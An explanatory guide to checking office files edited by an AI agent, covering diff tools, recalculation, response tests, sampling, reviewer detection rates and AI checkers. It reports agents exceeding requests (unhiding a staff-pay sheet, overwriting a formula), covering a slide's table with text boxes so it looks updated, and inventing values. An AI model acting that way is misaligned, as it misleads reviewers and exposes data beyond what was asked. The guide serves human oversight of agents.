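Microsoft's Spreadsheet Compare distinguishes a changed formula from a total that changed only because its inputs did. In an example from Microsoft's *Basic tasks in Spreadsheet Compare*, somebody replaces provisional fourth-quarter figures with final ones, which changes the year's totals. One total also changes because somebody corrected its formula, which had added only three quarters. The program marks that cell as a changed formula, so the correction doesn't get lost among the other new totals.

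The program has to work out which cells in the old and new files correspond. If the agent inserts a row above the North count, the contents of B2 to B9 move down to B3 to B10. A tool that compares the files address by address then reports differences in nine cells, although no figure has changed.

Better tools first align the two versions by finding the longest series of rows and columns they have in common. *Comparing Spreadsheets* (Meerkerk, 2019) describes tests on randomly altered sheets in which one such algorithm, RowColAlign, made no errors, even in very hard cases where an older method that adjusted one row or column at a time had error rates of 52% to 96%. But those tests ignored formulas, and comparing two sheets of 10,000 rows each would require a table of 100 million entries in memory.

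Inserting a row also rewrites formulas, so `=B2*B3` becomes `=B3*B4`. Excel's R1C1 notation avoids this by giving each referenced cell's position relative to the formula. Both versions are then `=R[-2]C*R[-1]C`, which multiplies the cell two rows up by the cell one row up.

Even an accurate diff can be too long to read. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) proposes a *semantic diff*, which groups changes by the calculation behind them. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the paper's tool, PISTA, shows the formula and an explanation once instead of highlighting each cell. People who tried PISTA said that seeing the formulas made checking manageable. The grouping is safe only if software confirms that all 500 cells contain the same relative formula. Otherwise, it could hide a typed value that a reviewer needs to see.

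### What the comparison tools miss

Comparison tools most often miss changes to charts. Meerkerk tested ten tools on a small workbook with planted changes and on a large one with 202 worksheets. None of the ten reported changes to charts, moved cells, or hidden rows and columns. Two reported changes to cell comments, and only Spreadsheet Compare reported that a worksheet had become hidden or visible. Spreadsheet Compare took more than ten minutes on the large workbook, while some of the other tools crashed or never finished.

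Meerkerk was developing a new comparison tool with a software company, so he had a reason to look for weaknesses in existing ones. The products may also have improved since 2019. But some makers' documentation describes the same gaps. Ablebits' *How to Compare Two Sheets in Excel* says that its tool ignores charts, PivotTables, images and other embedded objects. SmartBear's *Review Spreadsheets* says that its Collaborator software can't show differences in charts, and suggests converting the spreadsheet to PDF. Comparing PDFs would show that a bar's height had changed, but the conversion would discard the formulas and the data behind the chart.

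| Tool | What it compares | What it misses or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet Compare | Typed values, results, formulas, macros, cell formats, hidden sheets | Missed charts, moved cells and hidden rows in the 2019 test; needs Windows and certain business editions |
| Excel's Show Changes | Recent edits to values and formulas | Charts, PivotTables, formatting, hiding of cells; sometimes old values |
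| Ablebits Compare Two Sheets | One worksheet with another | Embedded objects; needs the same layout and sort order in both |
| Collaborator | Two revisions of a spreadsheet | Charts, diagrams and embedded images |
| Word's Compare | Text, formatting, tables, headers, footnotes, text boxes, fields, comments | Has no setting for chart data or embedded workbooks |
| PowerPoint's Compare | Slides and reviewers' comments | Missing from current versions |

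A reviewer of slides, the last row, has no built-in diff. Microsoft's *Track changes in your presentation* says the feature is gone from PowerPoint for Windows as of version 2502 and isn't available in the Microsoft 365 versions for Mac and the web.

A short program can list what changed between the two decks. An Office file is a zip archive of smaller files, so the program can follow each slide's links to its chart, embedded workbook and speaker notes, and compare each of these across the decks. Wu and Wu inspected decks this way instead of reading values off screenshots. The program should also list tables and text boxes separately, because Jiang and colleagues warn that an agent may cover a slide's table with text boxes, making it look updated when the table itself hasn't changed.

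Having an AI compare pictures of the pages is a poor alternative. *WordInferBench* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 on screenshots from 280 pairs of Word documents, using at most three pages from each. Most of the changes the model reported were real, but it found only about a third of the actual changes. It usually noticed bold text and new colours but often missed spacing and fonts. The test covered formatting rather than figures, but a screenshot of a slide would also miss the £500,000 still stored behind the bar.

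Word's Compare covers most of what a reader sees in the report. Microsoft's *Application.CompareDocuments Method (Word)* lists a separate setting for each kind of content, so the reviewer should check that footnotes, text boxes and fields are switched on. By default, Word puts the result in a third document and leaves the two originals unchanged. According to Microsoft, if either version already contains tracked changes, Word asks the reviewer to accept them before comparing. The reviewer should list any pending suggestions first, or it will be hard to tell later which ones somebody had approved.

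Hidden material needs a separate search. Office's Document Inspector warns about embedded objects such as charts, according to Microsoft's *Embedded files or objects found*, but the warning doesn't show whether the data behind them is current. In Excel, a worksheet can also be "very hidden", which means it doesn't appear in the normal list of hidden sheets. ICAEW suggests checking for one by typing `=INFO("NUMFILE")` into a cell, which returns the number of worksheets. If no other workbook is open and all ordinary hidden sheets have been revealed, a number higher than the count of visible tabs means that at least one sheet is very hidden.

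A home-made diff program also needs testing. The reviewer can change a formula, a chart value and a speaker note in a copy of the originals, then check that the program reports all three changes. Wu and Wu tested the checker for their hardest tasks in a similar way. It accepted all 50 correct solutions and rejected all 50 sets of unedited files and 12 deliberately faulty sets.

### Sort each difference

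The diff of the three returned files has 12 entries. The reviewer labels each one *required* by the correction, *permitted* by the request or the firm's rules, or *unexplained*.

| Difference | Number | Group |
|---|---|---|
| B2 changes from 12,400 to 11,400 | 1 | Required |
| B4, B6, B8 and B9 show new results | 4 | Required |
| B6 loses its formula | 1 | Unexplained |
| The staff-pay sheet becomes visible | 1 | Unexplained |
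| The slide's headline has a new percentage and amount | 2 | Required |
| The bar drops to £475,000 | 1 | Required |
| The top of the chart's axis drops from £600k to £500k | 1 | Permitted |
| The report's share for North changes from 62% to 60% | 1 | Required |

B6 appears twice because its value had to change but it did not have to lose its formula. A reviewer who approves changes cell by cell could easily accept both.

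A change to the chart's axis is permitted because PowerPoint can rescale the axis automatically when the data changes. If a difference is unexplained, the reviewer should look for an instruction in the audit trail. If there isn't one, the change is an over-edit, even if it seems harmless. Agents have made hidden sheets visible while carrying out every requested change correctly, and the reviewer of a single workbook can't tell from the diff who else will open that workbook.

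A change in the "required" group can still have the wrong value. If the headline wrongly said "Revenue up 16%", the diff would still show a change where the reviewer expected one.

### Find what should have changed and did not

The diff doesn't show two of the four faults, because the phrase "a quarter" and the £500,000 behind the bar are the same in the old and new files.

Let *D* be the set of items that differ between the versions and *E* the set that should differ. Over-edits are in *D* but not in *E*, and under-edits are in *E* but not in *D*. The diff shows *D*, so the reviewer can check whether each change had a reason. But *E* has to come from another source, because it depends on what the figures mean and where people have used them. If an agent changes nothing, the diff is empty even when edits were needed. ICAEW makes the same point about review software in general, which "can't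 identify what might be missing".

The reviewer finds *E* with a forward check that starts at the corrected source, the ledger entry of 11,400, and includes reading the deck and the report. *E* has 11 items: the North count, the nine dependent figures that the correction makes wrong, and the second stored copy of the bar's value. The diff includes nine of the 11 and omits "a quarter" and the embedded £500,000.

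The tenth dependent, "£0.5m", also belongs on the reviewer's list, with a note that it is still correct.

It is best to write this list before opening the diff. ICAEW warns that most formulas in a workbook will be right, which can lull a reviewer into accepting a plausible one instead of challenging it. A diff full of sensible edits can have the same effect.

The search should also use the original files. *Data Clone Detection and Visualization*, by Hermans, Sedee and colleagues, presents an algorithm that looks for formula results copied elsewhere in a spreadsheet as plain values. A 500,000 pasted on another sheet matches the result of B6 in the original workbook, but not in the corrected one, where B6 shows 475,000. A text search of the deck and the report should likewise look for the old figures, in every form a writer might have used, including "25%", "a quarter", "500k" and "half a million".

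### Recalculate and reconcile

The results stored in a workbook aren't always current. Excel can be set to recalculate only on demand, and a program that edits the file directly may save a new input without recalculating the formulas that use it. The reviewer should force a full recalculation in a copy. If any result changes, the returned file was out of date.

The reviewer should next recalculate the figures independently of the workbook. Starting from the ledger's 11,400 units, they should get revenue of £475,000, growth of 18.75% and a 60% share for North. ICAEW calls this reperformance. If a wrong result would have serious consequences, it suggests having two people build separate solutions and reconcile the answers.

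Recalculation doesn't expose the typed total, because 475,000 is the right answer. A program can check the formula and the answer together. Jiang and colleagues did this for a cost tracker by testing whether two cells began with an equals sign, whether the formula used one of two suitable Excel functions, and whether the totals came to 9,125 and 3,385. Requiring particular functions is risky, since another formula might work equally well. The other two tests would work for almost any total.

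The reviewer then puts the figures from all the files side by side:

| Figure | Main workbook | Slide | Workbook behind the chart | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £475,000 | £475k | £500,000 | £0.5m |
| Growth | 18.75% | 19% | | A quarter |
| North's share | 60% | | | 60% |

A figure rounded to the nearest unit *u* agrees with its source when the two differ by no more than *u*/2. "£0.5m" is rounded to the nearest £100,000 and differs from the total by £25,000, so it passes. "19%" also passes, because it is 0.25 points too high and its allowance is 0.5. "A quarter", read as 25% to the nearest whole percent, is 6.25 points too high and fails. The workbook behind the chart shows whole pounds and is £25,000 out, so it fails too.

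The rule has to base the allowance for each figure on the precision shown. A single allowance of £50,000 for all revenue figures would accept "£0.5m" but would also accept the £500,000 behind the chart.

Wu and Wu point out that agreement isn't enough if every file repeats the same wrong value. Someone therefore also needs to compare B2 with the ledger before relying on the table's totals.

### Change an input and watch what moves

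The *response test* finds values that should be formulas. The reviewer changes one input in a copy of the workbook, recalculates, and checks whether each dependent cell changes by the expected amount. ICAEW recommends a similar procedure, delta testing, which compares the results of two scenarios. Excel's Watch Window displays the values and formulas of chosen cells from anywhere in the workbook while the reviewer edits the input.

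Suppose the reviewer raises North units by 100, from 11,400 to 11,500. At £25 each, North revenue and total revenue should both rise by £2,500. Growth should rise by 2,500 ÷ 400,000, or 0.625 percentage points. North's share should become 287,500 ÷ 477,500, or about 60.21%.

| Cell | Before the test | Expected | Returned workbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4, North revenue | £285,000 | £287,500 | £287,500 |
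| B6, total revenue | £475,000 | £477,500 | £475,000 |
| B8, growth | 18.75% | 19.375% | 18.75% |
| B9, North's share | 60% | 60.21% | 60.53% |

B6 is a typed value, so it doesn't change. Growth still has its formula, but it doesn't change either because it depends on B6. North's share changes too much because it divides the new North revenue by the old total. A test that only checked whether each cell had changed would have passed North's share.

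All three failures have the same cause. The reviewer should start with the failed cell nearest the input, put `=B4+B5` back into B6, and repeat the test. The other two cells will then give the expected results without any repair.

Each input needs its own test. If the agent had changed the North revenue formula to `=B2*25`, revenue would still respond correctly to a change in units. Raising the price by £1 should add £11,400 to North revenue, but revenue would stay the same because the price is typed into the formula. Changing both inputs at once would show that something was wrong, but not which input the formula had stopped using.

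The size of the change matters when a formula contains a threshold. Suppose another cell contains a formula for a staff bonus that is due when growth reaches 20%. Adding 100 units brings growth only to 19.375%, so the bonus should stay at zero whether or not the formula works. Adding 200 units brings revenue to £480,000 and growth to exactly 20%, so the bonus should appear.

Setting inputs to zero is a quick extra test. With no sales in either region, total revenue should be zero, but the typed total would still show £475,000. ICAEW advises investigating any result that isn't zero. Some odd results are correct, though, such as the error in North's share, where the formula would divide by zero.

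Running the same tests on the original workbook separates new damage from old. If a cell failed to respond before the agent edited the file, a person probably typed over its formula. The cell still needs repair, but it isn't a reason to reject the agent's work.

A deliberately frozen figure will also fail, so the reviewer should accept one only if a label or source note marks it as fixed and gives the version it came from.

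### How much a sample can show

With ten dependents, the reviewer can check everything. Suppose instead that the files contain 600 figures, of which three are wrong, and the reviewer has time to check 60 at random. The sample misses all three only if each is among the 540 left unchecked. The chance of that is

540/600 × 539/599 × 538/598 ≈ 0.729

If three of the 600 figures are wrong, a reviewer who checks 60 of them at random has only about a 27% chance of finding even one error. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check 379.

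Sampling is better suited to showing that errors aren't common. Suppose the reviewer wants to be able to say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2% of figures are wrong. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of drawing *n* figures without an error would be 0.98^*n*. The sample must be large enough to bring this below 5%:

0.98^148 ≈ 0.0503 and 0.98^149 ≈ 0.0493

So the check takes a sample of 149 figures with no errors. The formula treats the supply of figures as unlimited. For a set of exactly 600, 132 would be enough, but 149 is enough for a set of any size.

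If one of the 149 turns out to be wrong, the sample no longer supports the claim. A reviewer who wants to allow for one error has to plan from the start to check 236 figures. Correcting the wrong figure doesn't make the sample clean, because the error is still evidence about the figures nobody checked.

The files may also contain more errors than a clean sample suggests. Two per cent of 600 is 12, so 11 figures could still be wrong. Those errors might be tolerable in a table of background statistics but not in a headline.

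The reviewer has to pick individual figures at random, not whole slides. Suppose the 600 figures are on 60 slides, ten to a slide, and all three errors are on the same slide. Checking every figure on six random slides also means checking 60 figures, but with only a 10% chance of including that slide. This case is realistic because agents' failures tend to cluster. The calculations also assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong figure in the sample, which people don't reliably do.

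### What to check by program and what to read first

Sampling saves time only when each check takes a person some effort. Once somebody has written a program to do the checking, comparing 600 cells takes hardly longer than comparing 60, so the program should check every formula, stored chart value and hidden sheet, and every number it can match across files.

The remaining figures may be few enough to read in full. If the program can handle 520 of the 600 figures, a person has 80 left, mostly phrases such as "almost a fifth" whose meaning depends on the sentence. Reading all 80 takes fewer checks than the sample of 149 and skips none of them. Sampling makes sense for, say, 5,000 ledger entries that somebody has to compare with paper invoices, provided the firm can accept a few undetected errors.

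Whatever the method, the reviewer should start with the figures that would do the most harm if they were wrong. ICAEW advises concentrating on the calculations behind the critical outputs, while remembering that several small errors can add up to a large one. A reasonable order is:

1. Figures that decide something, such as a payment or whether the firm meets a loan condition.
2. Inputs with many dependents, such as the North count.
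3. Figures in headlines and summaries, which people are most likely to repeat.
4. Other figures that the agent changed or should have changed.
5. Everything else.

A figure's size is a poor guide to its place in this list. If the staff bonus depends on growth of 20%, the growth rate is the most important number in the example, because the old 25% would trigger the bonus and the correct 18.75% would not.

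Errors in the last group can still matter because it includes protected content that the agent may have damaged. The program should compare everything it can in this group, and the random sample should come from the rest.

An AI can do some of the reading, preferably in a session without access to the first agent's summary. Its instructions need regular revision. Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026) note in *DUET* that a stronger agent may produce plausible work whose errors are harder to spot than a weak agent's obvious failures. They alternately revised the instructions of a working agent and of the agent that graded it, and both agents improved on all four benchmarks, one of which involved spreadsheets. A firm can do something similar by hand, adding a check to its list whenever a new kind of fault gets through.

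### When to accept the set and when to start again

Before anyone signs off the three files, the reviewer should be able to show that:

1. The originals are intact, and the record identifies the version of each file that the agent received.
2. The corrected input matches its source record.
3. Every difference is required or permitted, and none is unexplained.
4. Every item on the forward-check list has the right new value or a note explaining why it didn't need one.
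5. A full recalculation changes nothing, and an independent calculation gives the same key results.
6. The files agree to the precision they display, including the data behind charts.
7. Each dependent responds correctly to its inputs, unless a label says that it is fixed.
8. Somebody has checked every figure that decides something, and any sample has a stated size and result.

The set from Monday night fails four of these criteria. The lost formula fails 3 and 7, the visible sheet fails 3, and the stale phrase and chart data fail 4 and 6.

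ICAEW recommends recording the version reviewed, the reviewer, the date, the work done, the findings, the corrections and how much they changed the results. It also warns that a colleague's quick check can soon turn into a claim that somebody has "audited" the spreadsheet, so the record should describe what the reviewer did, not just that a review took place. ICAEW would put this record on a separate worksheet in the workbook to keep them together. With three files, it is simpler to store one record beside the set, which also avoids editing the workbook after checking it.

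If the set fails, the reviewer can repair it or reject it. Repair is sensible when the faults are few, their causes are clear, and the diff covered everything in the files. In the example, the reviewer could restore one formula, hide one sheet, update one chart value and rewrite one phrase. Each repair is a new edit, though, so the diff, the reconciliation and the response test have to run again. ICAEW also wants another review after any later amendment.

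It is safer to reject the whole set and redo the job from the originals if:

- The agent changed a source record, such as the ledger.
- The agent worked from the wrong version of a file.
- Unexplained changes appear in several places, or the reviewer can't tell how far they extend.
- Typed values have replaced formulas across a whole block of cells.
- A random sample of supposedly untouched figures contains an error.

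In each of these cases, correcting only the faults found so far would probably leave others in place. Someone who keeps the good deck and redoes only the workbook also risks combining files from two different runs. The deck may contain figures from the rejected workbook, and a reviewer who has already approved it may not check it again.

Rerunning the agent on the original files usually takes little of anyone's time, but the second attempt can fail where the first succeeded, so it needs the same full review. The new request should name the earlier faults, for example by telling the agent to type only into B2 and to update the data behind the chart. If the second set of edits also fails, the analyst should give the agent one file at a time or, for a correction with ten dependents, make the edits by hand.

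## How many errors reviewers catch

Reading the returned files helps only if the reviewer recognises a wrong figure. The *detection rate* is the share of existing errors that a reviewer finds. It averaged 60% across nine spreadsheet inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, according to Panko's 2016 review. Cell error rates are low, so people are much better at avoiding errors than at finding them.

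Some errors are much harder to find than others. In an experiment by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying complexity. Seven of the errors were each missed by more than 60% of participants, and three of those by more than 90%. Fewer than 60% of participants caught even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14. In another experiment, Galletta and colleagues found that spreadsheet experience made inspectors faster but didn't help them find more errors.

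Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, gives rough detection rates for three kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Example | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A mistyped number or a reference to the wrong cell | 85% to 99% |
| Formula error | A wrong calculation, or a right one expressed wrongly | 40% to 60% |
| Modelling error | A misunderstood requirement or something left out | About 0% |

If Anderson's simplest errors were slips, his participants did much worse than the first row suggests. The last row includes omissions, such as a missing sales region, which a reviewer can overlook even after checking every cell. Panko advises inspectors to learn the requirements and the model's logic before they start, so they know what should be there.

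AI agents may be increasing these errors' share of the total. Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt in which an agent built a financial model with wrong results. For the Claude and GPT agents, which failed on fewer tasks than the others, misreading the task or poor professional judgement caused 85% of the faulty attempts, and errors in building or delivering the model caused 13%. For the weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. Nobody has measured how well people detect these misreadings, but they resemble the modelling errors in Panko's table. Invented values can also be hard to spot. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found some among otherwise valid results from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

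A 60% detection rate also makes the clean sample of 149 figures from the previous section too small. If 2% of figures are wrong and the reviewer recognises 60% of errors, the reviewer has only a 1.2% chance of finding an error in each figure sampled. For the same 95% confidence, the reviewer needs 249 clean figures, because 0.988^249 ≈ 0.0495. With 149, the confidence is about 83%.

### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

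If two reviewers each find 60% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, there is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance that both will miss a given error, so together they would find 84%. Three such reviewers would find about 94%.

Real groups of reviewers find about 80% of errors. In 2000, Panko based that figure on teams of programmers who went through software line by line, and his 2008 paper gives the same figure for teams inspecting spreadsheets. He recommends teams of three or more, and three independent reviewers would find well over 80%.

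The main reason is probably that reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors in a workbook are easy to find and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% of all errors on average. Two reviewers working independently will catch 99% of the easy errors but only 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. Three will catch about 83%.

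In general, if *p* is the chance that a reviewer finds a particular error, the share that two reviewers both miss is

average of (1 − *p*)² = (1 − average *p*)² + variance of *p*

In this example, both reviewers miss 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 of the errors. The first term is the share they would both miss if their misses were independent, and the second grows as errors differ more in difficulty. A second reviewer helps most with hard errors, raising their detection rate by 21 points, compared with nine for easy ones. This fits Panko's observation that teams gain almost entirely on the errors that individuals find hardest. But if no reviewer can see an error, adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help.

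Group inspection also differs from pooling separate lists because people in a meeting influence one another, so the 80% doesn't measure the overlap directly. The calculation is still a good reason to choose a second reviewer who knows different things from the first. In the example, someone from sales might notice the missing region, while someone from finance is more likely to notice the typed total in B6.

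People are poor judges of whether their work needs a second look. In one experiment, Panko and Featherman asked spreadsheet developers to estimate the chance that they had made an error. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of the developers had made one. Panko also warns against relying on glancing at the results to see whether they look reasonable, because people who find an error this way feel that they are good at finding errors, and people who find none conclude that the spreadsheet is correct.

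### Approving an agent's work step by step

Another approach is to involve the reviewer before the work is finished. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* tested this with its Excel agent, PISTA, which pauses at each step so the user can ask questions, correct the step, or try an alternative without losing the original.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did one task with PISTA and one with an equally capable baseline agent. The baseline made all its changes at once and wrote a summary. The tasks involved lookup formulas and data cleaning, and each had five parts.

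| Average per session | PISTA | Baseline | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 0.53 | 0.50 | None reported |
| Issues found | 2.12 | 1.75 | None reported |
| Coded points in the participant's explanation | 4.38 | 2.94 | *p* = 0.015 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 | *p* < 0.001 |

The third row comes from participants' explanations of what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted each mention of a step, a reason, a formula, a mistake or a specific cell. A *p* of 0.015 means chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 1.5% of such studies.

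The results are too imprecise to support the researchers' conclusion that overseeing agents requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than better review afterwards. With five parts per task, the 16 participants completed about 42 of 80 parts with PISTA and 40 with the baseline. Results also varied widely between sessions. If the two sets of sessions are treated as separate groups, the 0.03 difference in completion rate has a standard error of about 0.13, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement of 20 percentage points.

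The difference in issues found is also small, at 34 against 28 over all sessions, and these totals include issues that the tool flagged. The study doesn't report how many issues there were to find, so the totals can't be turned into detection rates. The clearest result is that people who approved every step still ended up with almost half of the task undone.

The study didn't test a better way to review finished work. Baseline users got a summary, without a comparison of formulas or a list of unexplained changes. The claim that participants caught errors they would have missed in a later review is based on interviews with them. Five of them credited PISTA's editable list of requirements, which appears before the agent starts work. A reviewer could also check finished files against that list.

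Participants' explanations are better evidence for PISTA. People who can describe how the agent calculated a figure will be better able to answer questions about it later. But some of the difference may come from participants repeating the explanations and formulas that PISTA had just shown them. Participants also rated PISTA as easier to steer, and they could correct one step without rewriting the whole request. That helps someone who is at the keyboard, but not an analyst who wants the job done overnight.

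One participant reported checking less because they trusted PISTA more and "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Another also trusted it more but kept checking by hand. Two remarks are too few to show which reaction is more common, but the first is a concern because PISTA's results were barely better than the baseline's. If a tool increases trust without reducing errors, more errors may get through.

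### Explanations and overreliance

The PISTA paper summarises a study by Gu and colleagues of how analysts verify analyses made by AI. The analysts used some strategies that followed the procedure and others that examined the data. A reviewer of the example workbook needs both, because reading the formulas reveals a total that was typed in rather than calculated, and comparing the data with the ledger reveals a wrong unit count.

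*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested three aids for checking data that an AI had extracted from documents. People saw the full source text, retrieved passages, or an explanation written by a language model. The explanations let people judge quickly, but led them to trust the AI too much and made them less likely to detect its errors.

In a large experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent. The same review describes three other interventions that sometimes reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at telling when to rely on the AI. Some participants became more confident after relying on it wrongly.

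Showing people a plan doesn't guarantee that they'll check it carefully either. The PISTA paper cites a 2025 study in which a plausible but flawed plan from an AI easily misled users. It also cites an older experiment in which features that forced people to think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance. But people preferred the easier systems, even though they performed worse with them.

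A link to the ledger entry would therefore help reviewers more than a paragraph explaining why the corrected North count of 11,400 is right, because they could check the number faster. The paragraph would mainly make the number more convincing. These studies didn't involve linked office files, so the size of the benefit there is unknown.

### AI as the checker

*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) tested how many of 12 planted errors 20 AI models could find in a simple profit-and-loss sheet for a computer chip factory. The test was part of a benchmark called FLARE. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 errors, 15 models found between 7 and 11, and the weakest found 2.

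The models made different mistakes from people. The more advanced models generally noticed wrong formula references, but many models missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. A harder test had four errors in triangle formulas, with one point for detecting each error and another for fixing it. The best score was three out of eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored one, so success on a simple sheet did not reliably predict success on a difficult one.

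Those models are now old, and current ones do much better on a related task. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models in October 2026 on medical physics calculations, such as how long to run a radiation beam. In one version, the model saw the inputs and a colleague's full worksheet, which was either correct or contained one planted error. In the other, it saw only the inputs and the colleague's result. A false alarm means the model called a correct calculation wrong.

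| Model | Errors caught with the worksheet | False alarms with the worksheet | Errors caught with the result only | False alarms with the result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 1% | 97% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |

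Five of the 12 models caught at least 96.7% of the errors in both versions and wrongly flagged no more than 4% of correct calculations. The average for people is 60%, but on different tasks. Most of the planted errors were large, with 55% changing the result by more than 20%. A simple rule that flagged unusual results without calculating anything caught 37% of the errors. None of the errors was in the inputs, so the test doesn't measure whether models catch mistakes like the original 12,400 in B2.

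False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose again that three of 600 figures are wrong and that the rates in the table apply. Given the workings, Claude Opus 5.5 would find all three errors and flag about six correct figures. Given only the results, GPT-6 Luna would probably find the same three but flag about 72 correct figures. The checker should therefore get the formulas and inputs as well as the displayed values.

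The checker's corrections need review before they are applied. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b raised 71 false alarms in total when given only results. Accepting the "corrected" value in any of them would have replaced a correct number with an incorrect one.

A model that can do a calculation correctly may still miss someone else's mistake in it. Nusrat ran a further test in which the colleague had left out a correction for distance from the radiation source. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but was one of three models that accepted 16 to 18 of 20 faulty worksheets. Claude Opus 5.5 applied it in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted six of 20 wrong results when it couldn't see the workings.

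Office files are less tidy than these worksheets. Claude Opus 4.6 fully repaired only 12% of the faulty workbooks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, although that task required fixing the errors as well as finding them. Laban and colleagues tested whether an AI judge could replace the programs that measured document damage in DELEGATE-52. GPT-5.4 compared the original and returned documents and rated how closely their meanings matched, from 0 to 100. Across 9,851 sampled comparisons, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.634 with the programs' scores, where 1 would mean both ranked the documents in the same order.

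For documents whose length had changed by no more than 20%, the correlation fell to 0.474. The judge's ratings therefore explained about 22% of the variation in damage among these harder cases (the correlation squared), compared with about 40% over the full sample. The judge tended to give high ratings to damaged documents that still looked like the original, so a high similarity rating isn't good evidence that the figures survived. The test doesn't show how well GPT-5.4 would do if asked to compare the figures one by one.

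The wording of a request can greatly affect how many errors a checker finds, especially omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people and models had more trouble spotting a missing premise in a chain of reasoning than a contradiction or an invented fact. Models detected 31% of the omissions when asked generally to find errors and 79% when given a list of error types, while false alarms stayed at 20%. Asking specifically about omissions raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. An analyst should therefore ask the checker to look for stale phrases and missing updates by name.

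### When the editor and the checker share a model

Suppose the first agent left "a quarter" in the report because it didn't recognise the phrase as a growth figure. A second session running the same model may read the phrase the same way and approve it, in which case its approval would add little evidence that the report is correct.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 openly available models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured what a checker adds by supposing that a model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer:

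gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

In a hypothetical case, a model gets 80% of its answers right, and every checker accepts 95% of the right ones. If the model checks itself and accepts half of its wrong answers, 88% of the accepted answers are correct (0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.10)), a gain of eight points over the original 80%. If a different model does the checking and accepts only a fifth of the wrong answers, 95% are correct (0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.04)), a gain of 15 points.

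Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked themselves and the largest when the checker came from a different model family. The more alike the two models' answers were, the less the checker added. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Part of the explanation may be that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a second check to find. The study used short problems with known answers and models smaller than today's best, so the size of the effect may differ for office files.

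It is also hard to tell why a model accepts its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, lists shared blind spots and a familiar style of answer as possible causes. Hiding which model did the work may therefore not solve the problem, because the checker can still have the same blind spots.

Repeating the check with the same model has a limit, as does adding similar human reviewers, because they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a checker always accepts a fifth of the editor's errors and has a 25% chance of accepting each of the others on each pass. It catches 60% on the first pass. If every pass independently caught 60% of the remaining errors, about 1% would survive five passes. With this checker, about 20% would survive, because it accepts the same fifth every time.

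In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Opus.

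Starting a new session alone did not improve the check much. A score combining errors found and false alarms rose from 27.1% to 28.6%, which could easily be chance. The experiment has one author, and many records of the same-model reviews lack the model's original output, so the exact percentages need confirmation.

A different company's model isn't fully independent either. Song cites Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, their wrong answers matched about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. The firm in the example should therefore choose a strong checker from another developer, but still use ordinary programs for arithmetic, formulas and file comparisons, because they don't process text the way a language model does.

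Thorne, Nusrat and Song all used planted errors, which may also make a checker look better than it is. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the ones that the agent it checks tends to make. To find out how well a checker works with a particular agent, a firm would have to test it on that agent's real mistakes, such as the four faults in Monday night's files. The test would also need correct edits, to count false alarms.
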